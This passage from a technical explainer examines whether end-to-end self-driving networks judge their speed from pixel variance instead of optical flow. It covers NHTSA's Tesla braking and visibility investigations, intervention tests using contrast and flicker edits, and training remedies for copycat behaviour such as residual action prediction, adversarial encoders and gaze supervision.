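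NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without any action by the manufacturer. By then it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Owners had sent 1,182 reports directly to NHTSA. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. NHTSA found no collisions, and cars stayed in their lanes. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard in closing the case but said the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

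Many complaints described sunny weather and shadows on the road, which at first sight fits a motion-cue explanation. A car's camera records more brightness change as the car passes through bands of shadow than on evenly lit tarmac. A controller that estimated its speed from pixel variance would therefore overestimate it, and would brake if it corrected towards a set speed.

But cruise control works from the car's measured speed, which shadows don't alter. A simpler explanation for the braking is that the system mistook a shadow for an obstacle. NHTSA also notes that some of Tesla's data was consistent with the switch from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Radar can measure an object's relative speed directly, so without it the car had one less check on what the cameras detected. A planning rule, such as slowing for a misread speed limit, could also cause braking on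 an empty road.

NHTSA's summaries do not describe the software in either case as an end-to-end network, so some of the incidents may involve conventional modules, to which the 2018 finding does not directly apply.

### What would settle the cause?

The same outward behaviour can have several causes, and the recordings from inside the car would differ for each.

| Explanation | Crashes in poor visibility | Unexpected braking | What recordings should show |
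|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error | FSD missed or lost a vehicle in several crashes | A shadow may have looked like an obstacle | A real vehicle missing from the system's output, or a false one present |
| Poor camera visibility | Central to the allegation | Possible in low sun | Glare, haze or blocked views in the images |
| Planning rule | Possible | Possible | Correct objects and speeds, followed by a poor plan |
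| Driver inattention | May explain the lack of intervention | Cannot explain why the car braked | Late or absent use of the pedals and wheel |
| Wrong motion cue | Untested | Untested | A speed error or poor plan that changes when only the cue changes |

A crash can have more than one explanation. For instance, fog might hide a vehicle from FSD, and the driver might be unprepared because there was no warning.

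To attribute a crash to pixel variance, investigators would need the recorded camera input, the exact version of the network and any other data it received. They would first replay the original recording through the network and check that it gives the same commands as it did in the car. If it doesn't, something is missing. For example, compression may have removed fine detail from the stored video, or the network may have used frames from before the recording began.

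They would then change only the suspected cue. Suppose a car in fog closes on a slower vehicle at 15 metres per second from 50 metres away. It needs to brake at

15²/(2 × 50) = 2.25 m/s²

but the network commands only 0.5. The investigators restore the contrast of the road and roadside without touching the vehicle ahead. If the command rises to 2.4, low contrast in the surroundings probably contributed to the crash. If it stays near 0.5 until they make the vehicle itself clearer, a missed detection is more likely.

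Restoring contrast also makes lane markings easier to see and optical flow easier to measure, so even the first result would not show that pixel variance was the cause. A second edit could add faint flicker to the road surface, which would raise the variance without adding steady motion. If both edits changed the braking in the same way, the case for variance would be stronger. Making the same edits to similar clips that ended safely would show whether the effect was specific to the crash. The replay can reliably test only the first decisions, because after a different command the car would have seen different images.

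Much of the necessary material exists. According to comma.ai's *openpilot Documentation*, openpilot by default records video from its road-facing cameras, the car's internal data and motion-sensor readings, and comma.ai already replays recorded routes to test new software. For each Tesla crash, NHTSA has requested the software version, video, vehicle logs and a rendering of the planned path. It has also asked Tesla to assess whether a newer way of processing camera signals would have improved detection and the system's response. That assessment concerns what would have happened with different software, not with a different motion cue.

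NHTSA can also reach a conclusion without identifying the cue the network used. It is investigating whether FSD recognised poor visibility and warned the driver in time, and the logs may show this regardless of how the network set the speed. The lack of incidents attributed to this reliance is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

### Safety cases when the cue is unknown

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If developers don't know which cue sets the speed, they can't assume that good performance in one set of conditions carries over to another.

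Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres without a dangerous speed error. If errors occur independently at a constant rate, developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three per million kilometres. But if only 1,000 of those kilometres (0.1%) were in dense fog, the fog driving alone lets them be equally confident only that the rate in fog is below about three per thousand kilometres. Evidence that the network's speed does not depend on contrast could justify giving the clear-weather distance more weight in estimating the fog rate.

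Developers who lack that evidence can test each important condition separately, restrict where the system drives or add safeguards that don't depend on the same cue. For example, openpilot's cruise-control ceiling limits the car's speed whatever the network infers from the images, although it can't make the car stop for an obstacle. FSD's degradation detection system is meant to cover poor visibility, such as fog and glare, but it might not react to a clear image of unusually smooth tarmac.

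In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla did not need federal approval before selling FSD. But in its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for some of the evidence that a safety case would need, including the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. The agency relies on a law that lets it investigate possible defects and demand information, with penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. It cites no rule that required Tesla to identify the cues behind FSD's speed control beforehand, though approval rules in other countries may differ.

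## How can developers detect and reduce the reliance?

Developers can test whether a network sets its throttle from pixel variance by changing the variance while keeping the motion the same, then checking whether the throttle changes. Inspecting the network's internal values is less conclusive, because a cue can be present there without controlling the car. Several training methods reduce a related fault, in which the network copies the driver's previous action. Their evaluations mostly measured driving scores or copying, and none measured reliance on pixel variance.

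### What saliency maps and probes leave open

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image to which a network responds most strongly. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) builds one from the last filter layer of a driving network by averaging the absolute responses of all the filters at each position, then enlarging the resulting grid to the size of the image. The average doesn't show which filter responded. If one filter measures flow at the edge of the road and another measures pixel variance there, the average is 5 whether their responses are 8 and 2 or 2 and 8.

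Another kind of map shows how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter in one frame. For a network whose output is the pixel variance V, this is

∂V/∂I_t = (2/N)(I_t − Ī)

which differs from zero wherever the pixel's brightness departs from its mean. That happens where texture moves past the pixel, and a flow detector responds in the same places. Both networks would produce maps that highlight hedges and gravel and leave out a clear sky.

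A probe, such as the obstacle decoder for Alpamayo-1.5, is a small model that developers train to predict some quantity from a network's internal values. In ordinary recordings, flow and variance rise together, so a probe can appear to find one when the network encodes only the other. If their correlation is 0.95, a linear probe can explain 0.95², or 90%, of the variation in flow using a unit that encodes only variance. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the quantity it predicts, as the Alpamayo-1.5 tests illustrated.

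In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues applied a probe and an intervention to three networks that drive in the CARLA simulator. The probe, a small two-layer network, predicted the previous action. For the intervention, they took moments when the car was moving and the driving network would have kept driving. They replaced every earlier frame with the current one, so that the car appeared stationary, and counted how often the driving network stopped.

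| Training method | Probe's error | Stopped when history was frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning from several frames | 0.0483 | 40.88% |
| Extra weight on moments when the action changes | 0.0504 | 22.96% |
| Residual action prediction | 0.0750 | 16.18% |

The probe gives nearly the same result for the first two networks, although the second stopped only slightly more than half as often as the first. The intervention is better evidence of copying because it measures what the network does. But a frozen clip has neither flow nor pixel variance, so this test cannot show which absence made the car seem stationary.

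### Changing one cue at a time

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tested a planner developed at the self-driving company Waymo. The planner receives a drawn top-down map instead of camera images, which made it unusually easy to change a single cue. They could erase a stop sign or a vehicle and leave everything else unchanged. They ran 20 scenarios with and without stop signs and 20 with and without other vehicles, and the planner behaved correctly in all of them. If the scenarios were a random sample, the failure rate for each cue could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

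Editing a camera clip takes more care, but one change is nearly as clean. To scale the contrast by a factor c, developers can replace each brightness I with

I′ = m + c(I − m)

where m is the mean brightness of the whole clip. Each pixel's variance becomes c²V. The edit multiplies both sides of the brightness constancy equation by c, so the image speed v stays the same.

The next table lists six tests. The variance reader is the hypothetical estimator described earlier. A "flow reader" here estimates speed from the direction and size of the flow, after correcting for contrast.

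| Change to the clip | Variance reader | Flow reader |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the contrast, same motion | Reading falls to half or less | Hardly changes until noise dominates |
| Add flicker to a stationary clip | Registers motion | Registers little or no steady motion |
| Reverse the frames | Same reading | Registers backward motion |
| Shuffle the frames | Same reading | Loses the steady motion |
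| Play the clip faster | Rises until it saturates | Rises |
| Add an obstacle in the lane, same speed history | Hardly changes | Can register the obstacle's approach |

Developers can check the other tests by changing the playback speed. If faster clips leave the throttle unchanged, the network probably doesn't use motion to set it, and developers can't conclude anything about pixel variance from a lack of response to shuffling. Reversal and shuffling repeat the 2018 manipulations. Reporting how far each one moves the throttle, in the same units as the effect of playback speed, would fill the main gap in that experiment.

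In the contrast test, a network may use less throttle at low contrast because it learned from people who drove more slowly in fog, not because it misjudges its speed. Adding flicker helps to distinguish the two explanations. If a network's throttle rises with apparent speed, as in 2018, a network that relies on variance should give less throttle when contrast falls and more when the scene flickers. A network that is only cautious in strange conditions should give less in both cases.

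Developers can also measure how much of the throttle's response to motion comes from contrast-dependent cues. Let u₀ be the throttle for a clip at double speed, u_s the throttle for the same scene at normal speed, and u_c the throttle for the double-speed clip at half contrast. The ratio

R = (u_c − u₀)/(u_s − u₀)

should be about 1 for a variance reader that has not saturated, and about 0 for a flow reader. For example, throttles of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.32 give R = 0.8. Starting from the double-speed clip avoids interpolated frames, because the original recording serves as the slow version.

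In the obstacle test, developers add a stationary vehicle to the lane and keep the ego history the same. This test matters most for planners that receive their speed as a number, since contrast and frame order may have little effect on them. The vehicle changes few pixels and may even lower the variance that some networks rely on, because it hides part of the moving road. Flow is more useful because it gives the time until contact, Z/V, which is a point's distance from the image centre, x, divided by its outward speed, xV/Z. For a stationary lorry 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, this time is 2 seconds. A network could use it to decide when to brake, but one that uses flow only to estimate its own speed would not brake for the lorry.

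#### When the test clip is itself unfamiliar

An edited clip may fall outside the training data, in which case the network may respond more to the unfamiliar images than to the changed cue. Tampuu and colleagues found that clips sped up by skipping frames produced internal activity further from that of the training examples than ordinary clips did.

Sham edits can help estimate this effect. For instance, adding the same small amount of brightness to every pixel in every frame changes the images but leaves both variance and flow unchanged. If the throttle moves as much as it did in the contrast test, the edit itself is probably the cause. Lowering contrast in small steps also helps. At 95%, 90% and 80% contrast, the images still look ordinary, and the estimate of a network that relies on variance should fall steadily. A response that appears only at 20% contrast is harder to interpret.

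The most convincing comparison uses unedited footage, which a test driver can record by holding 50 km/h on the same road in bright sun and under cloud, or on old and new tarmac. These pairs differ in more than one respect, so they complement the edited clips rather than replace them.

### Removing the previous action

The best-studied remedies target the copycat problem. Relying on pixel variance to set the throttle may be a form of copying, so these methods could help, but a better driving score would not show that they had reduced the reliance. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a study of driving models that process both images and text, argues that standard driving metrics cannot distinguish causal reasoning from shortcuts.

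#### An adversary

Wen and colleagues split the imitating network into an encoder, which turns recent observations into a list of numbers e, and a decoder F, which turns e into an action. They also train an adversary network D to predict the expert's previous action from e, and train the encoder to make that prediction worse.

Removing everything about the previous action would do harm, because the right action now usually resembles the last one. The adversary therefore also receives the current action a_t. It gains from e only if e contains something about the previous action a_{t−1} that a_t does not already reveal, so the encoder has to remove only this excess. In simplified form, the encoder and decoder minimise

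ℓ(F(e), a_t) + λK − αℓ(D(e, a_t), a_{t−1})

where ℓ measures prediction error, K penalises the amount of information in e, and λ and α are weights.

Average reward rose for all six simulated robots, which received joint positions but no speeds. It increased from 293 to 1,086 for the one-legged Hopper, but only from 565 to 671 for the humanoid, whose expert earned 4,963.

To test for the copied cue directly, Wen and colleagues also trained a probe in Hopper to predict the previous action from e and the current action. Its mean squared error was 0.00038 for plain cloning and 0.00597 with the adversary. A probe that received only the current action had an error of 0.00500, so with the adversary, e added almost no information about the previous action. The adversary more than doubled the reward, but it also raised the error in imitating the expert on held-out recordings from 0.00089 to 0.00948.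 A developer who chose between the two networks by held-out error would therefore have kept the one with the lower reward.

The method doesn't yet work well with images, which is its main weakness for driving. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement in image-based tasks. In Chuang and colleagues' CARLA tests, the method completed an average of 31.2 episodes in dense traffic, compared with 34.1 for plain cloning.

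In principle, developers could adapt the adversary to pixel variance. The adversary would take e and the car's measured speed and predict the clip's pixel variance, which would push the encoder to discard information in the variance that is unrelated to speed, such as contrast and texture. Wen and colleagues did not try this version.

#### Predicting the change in action

Chuang and colleagues avoid the adversary by changing what the history has to predict. One part of their network, the memory module, receives the current frame and six earlier ones. They train it to predict the residual

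r_t = a_t − a_{t−1}

which is the change in the driver's action. If the throttle stays at 0.30, the target is 0, and knowing the previous throttle is of little use. If the driver goes from 0 to 0.50 when a pedestrian clears the road, the target is 0.50, and the module has to find a reason in the images. A second part of the network receives the current frame and the memory module's features, and outputs the action. A barrier prevents its training errors from altering the memory module, since they could reintroduce the copying.

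They used NoCrash to compare this design with networks that received one frame or several. The table gives the number of successful episodes, averaged over three training runs.

| Conditions | Traffic | One frame | Several frames | Residual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | Regular | 37.6 | 67.1 | 78.1 |
| Training town and weather | Dense | 13.1 | 34.1 | 52.0 |
| New weather | Regular | 18.3 | 26.0 | 39.3 |
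| New weather | Dense | 5.7 | 6.0 | 19.0 |
| New town | Regular | 10.3 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| New town | Dense | 2.0 | 15.3 | 25.7 |

The one-frame network has no history to copy from, but it did worst, so removing motion information altogether is a poor remedy. The frozen-history test supports the claim that residual prediction reduces copying as well as raising the score.

In another experiment, they trained the memory module to predict the previous action itself, which is exactly the information they wanted to remove. The network still completed 47.0 episodes in dense traffic, so much of the gain over 34.1 may come from splitting the network into two parts. The residual target added about five more episodes, roughly the spread between training runs.

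Residual prediction may also reduce the network's reliance on pixel variance, because the level of variance indicates the current throttle better than the next change in throttle. The frozen-history test can't confirm this, and Chuang and colleagues did not vary a clip's contrast to test it.

#### Hiding past motion at random

ChauffeurNet receives up to eight seconds of the car's past positions. Bansal and colleagues worried that it would learn to stop at a stop sign only when those positions already showed the car slowing. They therefore removed the past positions from half of the training examples, leaving only the current position, so that the network had to predict the driver's next movements from the rest of its input.

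They never measured the effect of hiding the history, because every version they tested included it. The simplest version, with no other remedy, hit a parked car in about half of 20 scenarios and sometimes got stuck behind it. The final version hit it in 10%. That version had also trained on artificially disturbed paths, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. For a random share of examples, its training ignored the human's path. These additions account for the improvement. Erasing stop signs tested a cue directly, but only in the finished planner, so it didn't show how much hiding the history contributed.

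Later researchers applied the idea to whole observations by randomly dropping past frames. In Chuang and colleagues' tests in dense traffic, this raised the number of successful episodes only from 34.1 to 35.6. In Wen and colleagues' tests, it lowered the reward in five of the six robot tasks. They point out that a past action is spread across many inputs in such tasks, whereas ChauffeurNet's past positions form a separate input that is easy to remove. Dropping camera frames also removes the optical flow that a network needs to judge motion properly.

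### Optical flow and varied contrast

Developers can also calculate optical flow before the images reach the network. Fernandez (2018), in *Two-stream Convolutional Networks for End-to-end Learning of Self-driving Cars*, used a standard algorithm to estimate the flow between successive frames and coded its direction and speed as colours. He trained steering networks on 6.2 hours of driving from comma.ai. Using flow instead of raw images reduced the typical steering error from 20.55 to 14.21 degrees for a simple network and from 17.76 to 12.58 degrees for a larger one.

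Combining one raw image with the flow reduced the error only slightly further, to 12.52 degrees, but made the steering much smoother. Fernandez attributes the smoothness to also training the network to predict the previous steering angle. That task encourages the network to retain the previous action, which is the opposite of what Wen and colleagues recommend. A network that copies its previous action would also steer smoothly on recorded data.

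This input design would remove one way for the network to measure pixel variance, because a single raw image contains no variation over time. The network could still misuse the flow, for example by treating its average size as speed and ignoring distance. In fog or on bare tarmac, the flow algorithm may find too little texture and return almost no flow, which would again make the apparent speed too low. Fernandez tested only steering errors on recordings, so the results don't show how the design affects throttle or which cue the network used.

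Flow can also serve as a teaching signal. Developers add an output that predicts flow, train it together with the driving outputs, and remove it before the car drives, which avoids the cost of calculating flow on the road. The loss becomes

L = L_drive + λL_flow

This encourages the shared layers to represent flow but doesn't make the throttle output depend on it. Codevilla and colleagues' speed-prediction branch has the same limitation.

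Changing the training data can act on the throttle more directly. In the earlier toy network, the throttle is w₁f + w₂p, with a flow signal f = s and a variance signal p = 3s, where s is the car's speed. Suppose that developers now multiply the contrast of each training clip by a random factor c with a mean of 1 and a variance of σ², and leave the driver's throttle unchanged. The variance signal becomes 3cs, and the expected squared error is

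s²[(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)² + 9w₂²σ²]

With random contrast, only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 gives no error, so training should favour flow.

The same factor has to apply to every frame of a clip. Changing each frame separately also makes variance less reliable, but the added flicker makes flow harder to measure. Many networks, including Fernandez's, already train with random changes of colour and brightness, but he did not report how these changes affected which cue his network used. The toy result assumes a perfect flow signal. If flow is noisier than variance, the best compromise may keep some weight on variance.

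### Using the driver's gaze

GABRIL is a training method that uses an eye tracker to identify what mattered to the driver. Banayeeanzade and colleagues turn each recorded gaze point into a soft bright patch on a dark mask and add fainter patches for the moments just before and after. They then penalise the difference between this mask, g, and the network's saliency map, M:

L = L_BC + λ‖M − g‖²

where L_BC is the ordinary imitation loss. This pushes the network to respond strongly where the driver looked and weakly elsewhere. The car doesn't need an eye tracker once training is over.

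The GABRIL experiment in CARLA used 71 minutes of training data from ten driving tasks chosen for their potential to cause causal confusion. GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes like those in the recordings and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and light. Only one network was trained per method, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gain. An earlier gaze method makes the network more likely to ignore areas the driver did not look at. In a driving simulator, it increased the average distance before an infraction by 55.2% compared with ignoring areas at random, according to *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019). Neither driving experiment tested a particular cue.

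Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a misleading cue in 15 Atari games by displaying the previous action as a symbol on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done. On average across the games, the symbol lowered plain cloning's score by about 30% and GABRIL's by about 22%. Gaze training therefore reduced the harm from the symbol but left most of it.

The symbol has its own position on the screen, and players have no reason to look at it. Pixel variance, however, comes from the same hedges and road surface as optical flow, so a mask that marks where to look cannot emphasise one over the other. The mask could even weaken useful flow, because on a straight road a driver often looks far ahead, where the image hardly moves, and the fast flow at the edges falls outside the mask. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design GABRIL for the copycat problem, which arises over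 time.

### Changing what the planner imitates

Human drivers wander within their lanes for reasons that a network can't see in the images. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, argue that imitating this noise contributes to causal confusion. They take part of the training target from the network's own perception instead. The planner learns to choose a lane and follow its centre line, and a penalty applies when its path would overlap the predicted position of another road user. For each moment of overlap, the penalty is

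max(0, β − d)

where d is the distance between the two positions and β is a fixed margin.

On Bench2Drive, the planner reached a driving score of 78.08, compared with 42.35 for VAD, which has a similar design. In merging and overtaking scenarios, the mean success rate was 14.89% with imitation alone, 34.10% when the lane targets were added, and 54.17% when the collision penalty was also added. The planner's comfort score was lower than VAD's, at 12.37 compared with 46.01.

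The lane targets do little to change how the planner learns speed, because each target is the point on the centre line nearest to where the human was at that moment. If the human had covered 12 metres after two seconds, the target is still about 12 metres along the lane. The collision penalty is more relevant, because it can teach the planner to slow down even when no human in the recordings did. The planner succeeded in 55.00% of emergency braking scenarios, compared with 18.64% for VAD. But the penalty works only for road users that the network detects, and Huang and colleagues name perception errors as the main limitation. They report overall results and did not alter any cue while holding the others fixed.

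*CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates speed-keeping from reactions to traffic more explicitly. It first calculates a nominal path from the map, the navigation command and the car's current speed, as if there were no other road users. A second stage then learns the difference between this path and the one the human driver took. Suppose a car at 10 metres per second would cover 40 metres in four seconds, but the driver stops after 12 metres because of a lorry. The second stage has to produce a correction of −28 metres, and predicting that the car will keep its speed does not reduce the error. On an empty road the correction is close to zero, so long stretches of steady driving no longer dominate what this stage learns. However, this stage also receives the car's current state, which may reveal that the driver is already braking.

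CausalDrive scores 91.2 on the first version of NAVSIM. This is weak evidence that it responds to traffic, since MemoryDrivoR scored 91.1 without any traffic in its input. Wei and colleagues also report gains in interactive scenes, where drivers departed furthest from the nominal path. These gains are more relevant, but they don't isolate a cue either.

### Learning from the network's own driving

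In closed-loop reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulation and training favours actions that lead to good outcomes, such as finishing the route without a collision. Copying the human's speed is not rewarded in itself. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a planner fine-tuned this way in simulated scenes generated from NAVSIM recordings. It reports substantial improvements over leading end-to-end planners, again in overall outcomes: collision rate, scenario completion and the time margin before a collision.

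Whether such training removes a wrong cue depends on the simulated conditions. If every scene has ordinary contrast, a network that judges speed from variance can still earn the full reward. Rare conditions provide only a weak training signal. If fog appears in 1% of simulated drives, and misjudged speed raises the collision risk in those drives by 20 percentage points, the overall collision rate rises by 0.2 points. Developers who suspect a particular cue can simulate the conditions that expose it far more often than they occur on the road.

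An older method keeps imitation but has an expert label the situations that the network reaches by its own driving. Chuang and colleagues tested it in CARLA with 150,000 such labels. The resulting network completed 42.7 episodes in dense traffic, more than with plain cloning but fewer than with residual prediction, which limits what the network can take from its history and needed no extra labels.

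### Should the network receive the car's speed?

A network that receives the car's measured speed has much less need to estimate it from pixels. But it can easily learn to continue at that speed, as happens in the inertia problem and in the planners that hardly need their images.

Withholding the measured speed doesn't prevent a network from copying its past motion. None of the networks that Chuang and colleagues tested received the car's speed, but the one trained by plain cloning from several frames often stopped for an obstacle and never moved again, and freezing its history made it stop in 40.88% of cases. It must have inferred its own motion from the images. A network without a speed input can therefore still copy its past motion, and it may also misjudge that motion in fog.

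Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) try a compromise in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that plans from the scene without ego status and another that plans mainly from ego status, and a final stage combines the two. To measure the remaining reliance, they gave AdaptiveAD and VAD false speeds on nuScenes. The table shows the average path error in metres.

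| Speed given to the planner | VAD | AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 | 2.41 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 | 2.74 |
| Zero | 5.54 | 4.08 |
| 100 metres per second | 14.93 | 5.06 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that AdaptiveAD is much less dependent on ego status, but its advantage is clear only when the planners are given a speed of 100 metres per second, which no working sensor would report on an ordinary road. AdaptiveAD's errors are smaller in absolute terms, but its error was already smaller with the true speed. A speed of zero multiplies the error by about nine in both planners, and half the true speed multiplies it by about five.

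Unlike most of the others, this experiment tests the cue itself. But as in Li and colleagues' test of VAD, a false speed would mislead any planner, so a large error doesn't prove a fault. Adding an obstacle while keeping the speed correct would be more informative. Tang and colleagues show AdaptiveAD avoiding a stopped vehicle that VAD would have hit, but they give only one example.

Withholding speed also degrades the scene branch. Without the car's motion, the network cannot align successive views properly, and moving objects blur in its top-down picture of the scene. Introducing the two branches raised the path error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres. Training the scene branch to reproduce features from the other branch brought the error back to 0.58, but those features contain ego status, so some of the shortcut could return with them. Tang and colleagues consider this risk minimal because the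 training concentrates on other road users and the remaining route to the planner is indirect. They base this on the design, and the false-speed test does not isolate the effect of the reproduced features.

Developers can also give the measured speed to a conventional controller and let the network decide where the car should stop. If the network places a stop 30 metres ahead, the controller can calculate the required deceleration as v²/(2d), which is 1.7 metres per second squared at 10 metres per second and 6.7 at 20. The network then has no speed reading to copy, and an error in its visual estimate of speed does not affect the braking calculation. The separation can't be complete, because the right decision sometimes depends on speed. When a light 30 metres ahead turns amber, a car at 10 metres per second should stop, but one at 20 may have to continue.

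Hiding the speed reading in half of the training examples, as ChauffeurNet did with past positions, might combine the benefits of both designs, but it may also teach a network that receives several camera frames to use the visual cue that the speed reading made unnecessary. When the reading is hidden, the network can reduce its loss by estimating speed from the pixels. Developers who train this way would need to run the contrast and flicker tests both with and without the speed reading. If the throttle follows contrast only when the reading is hidden, the visual cue matters mainly when the speed sensor fails. If the throttle follows contrast in both cases, supplying the correct speed has not removed the reliance.
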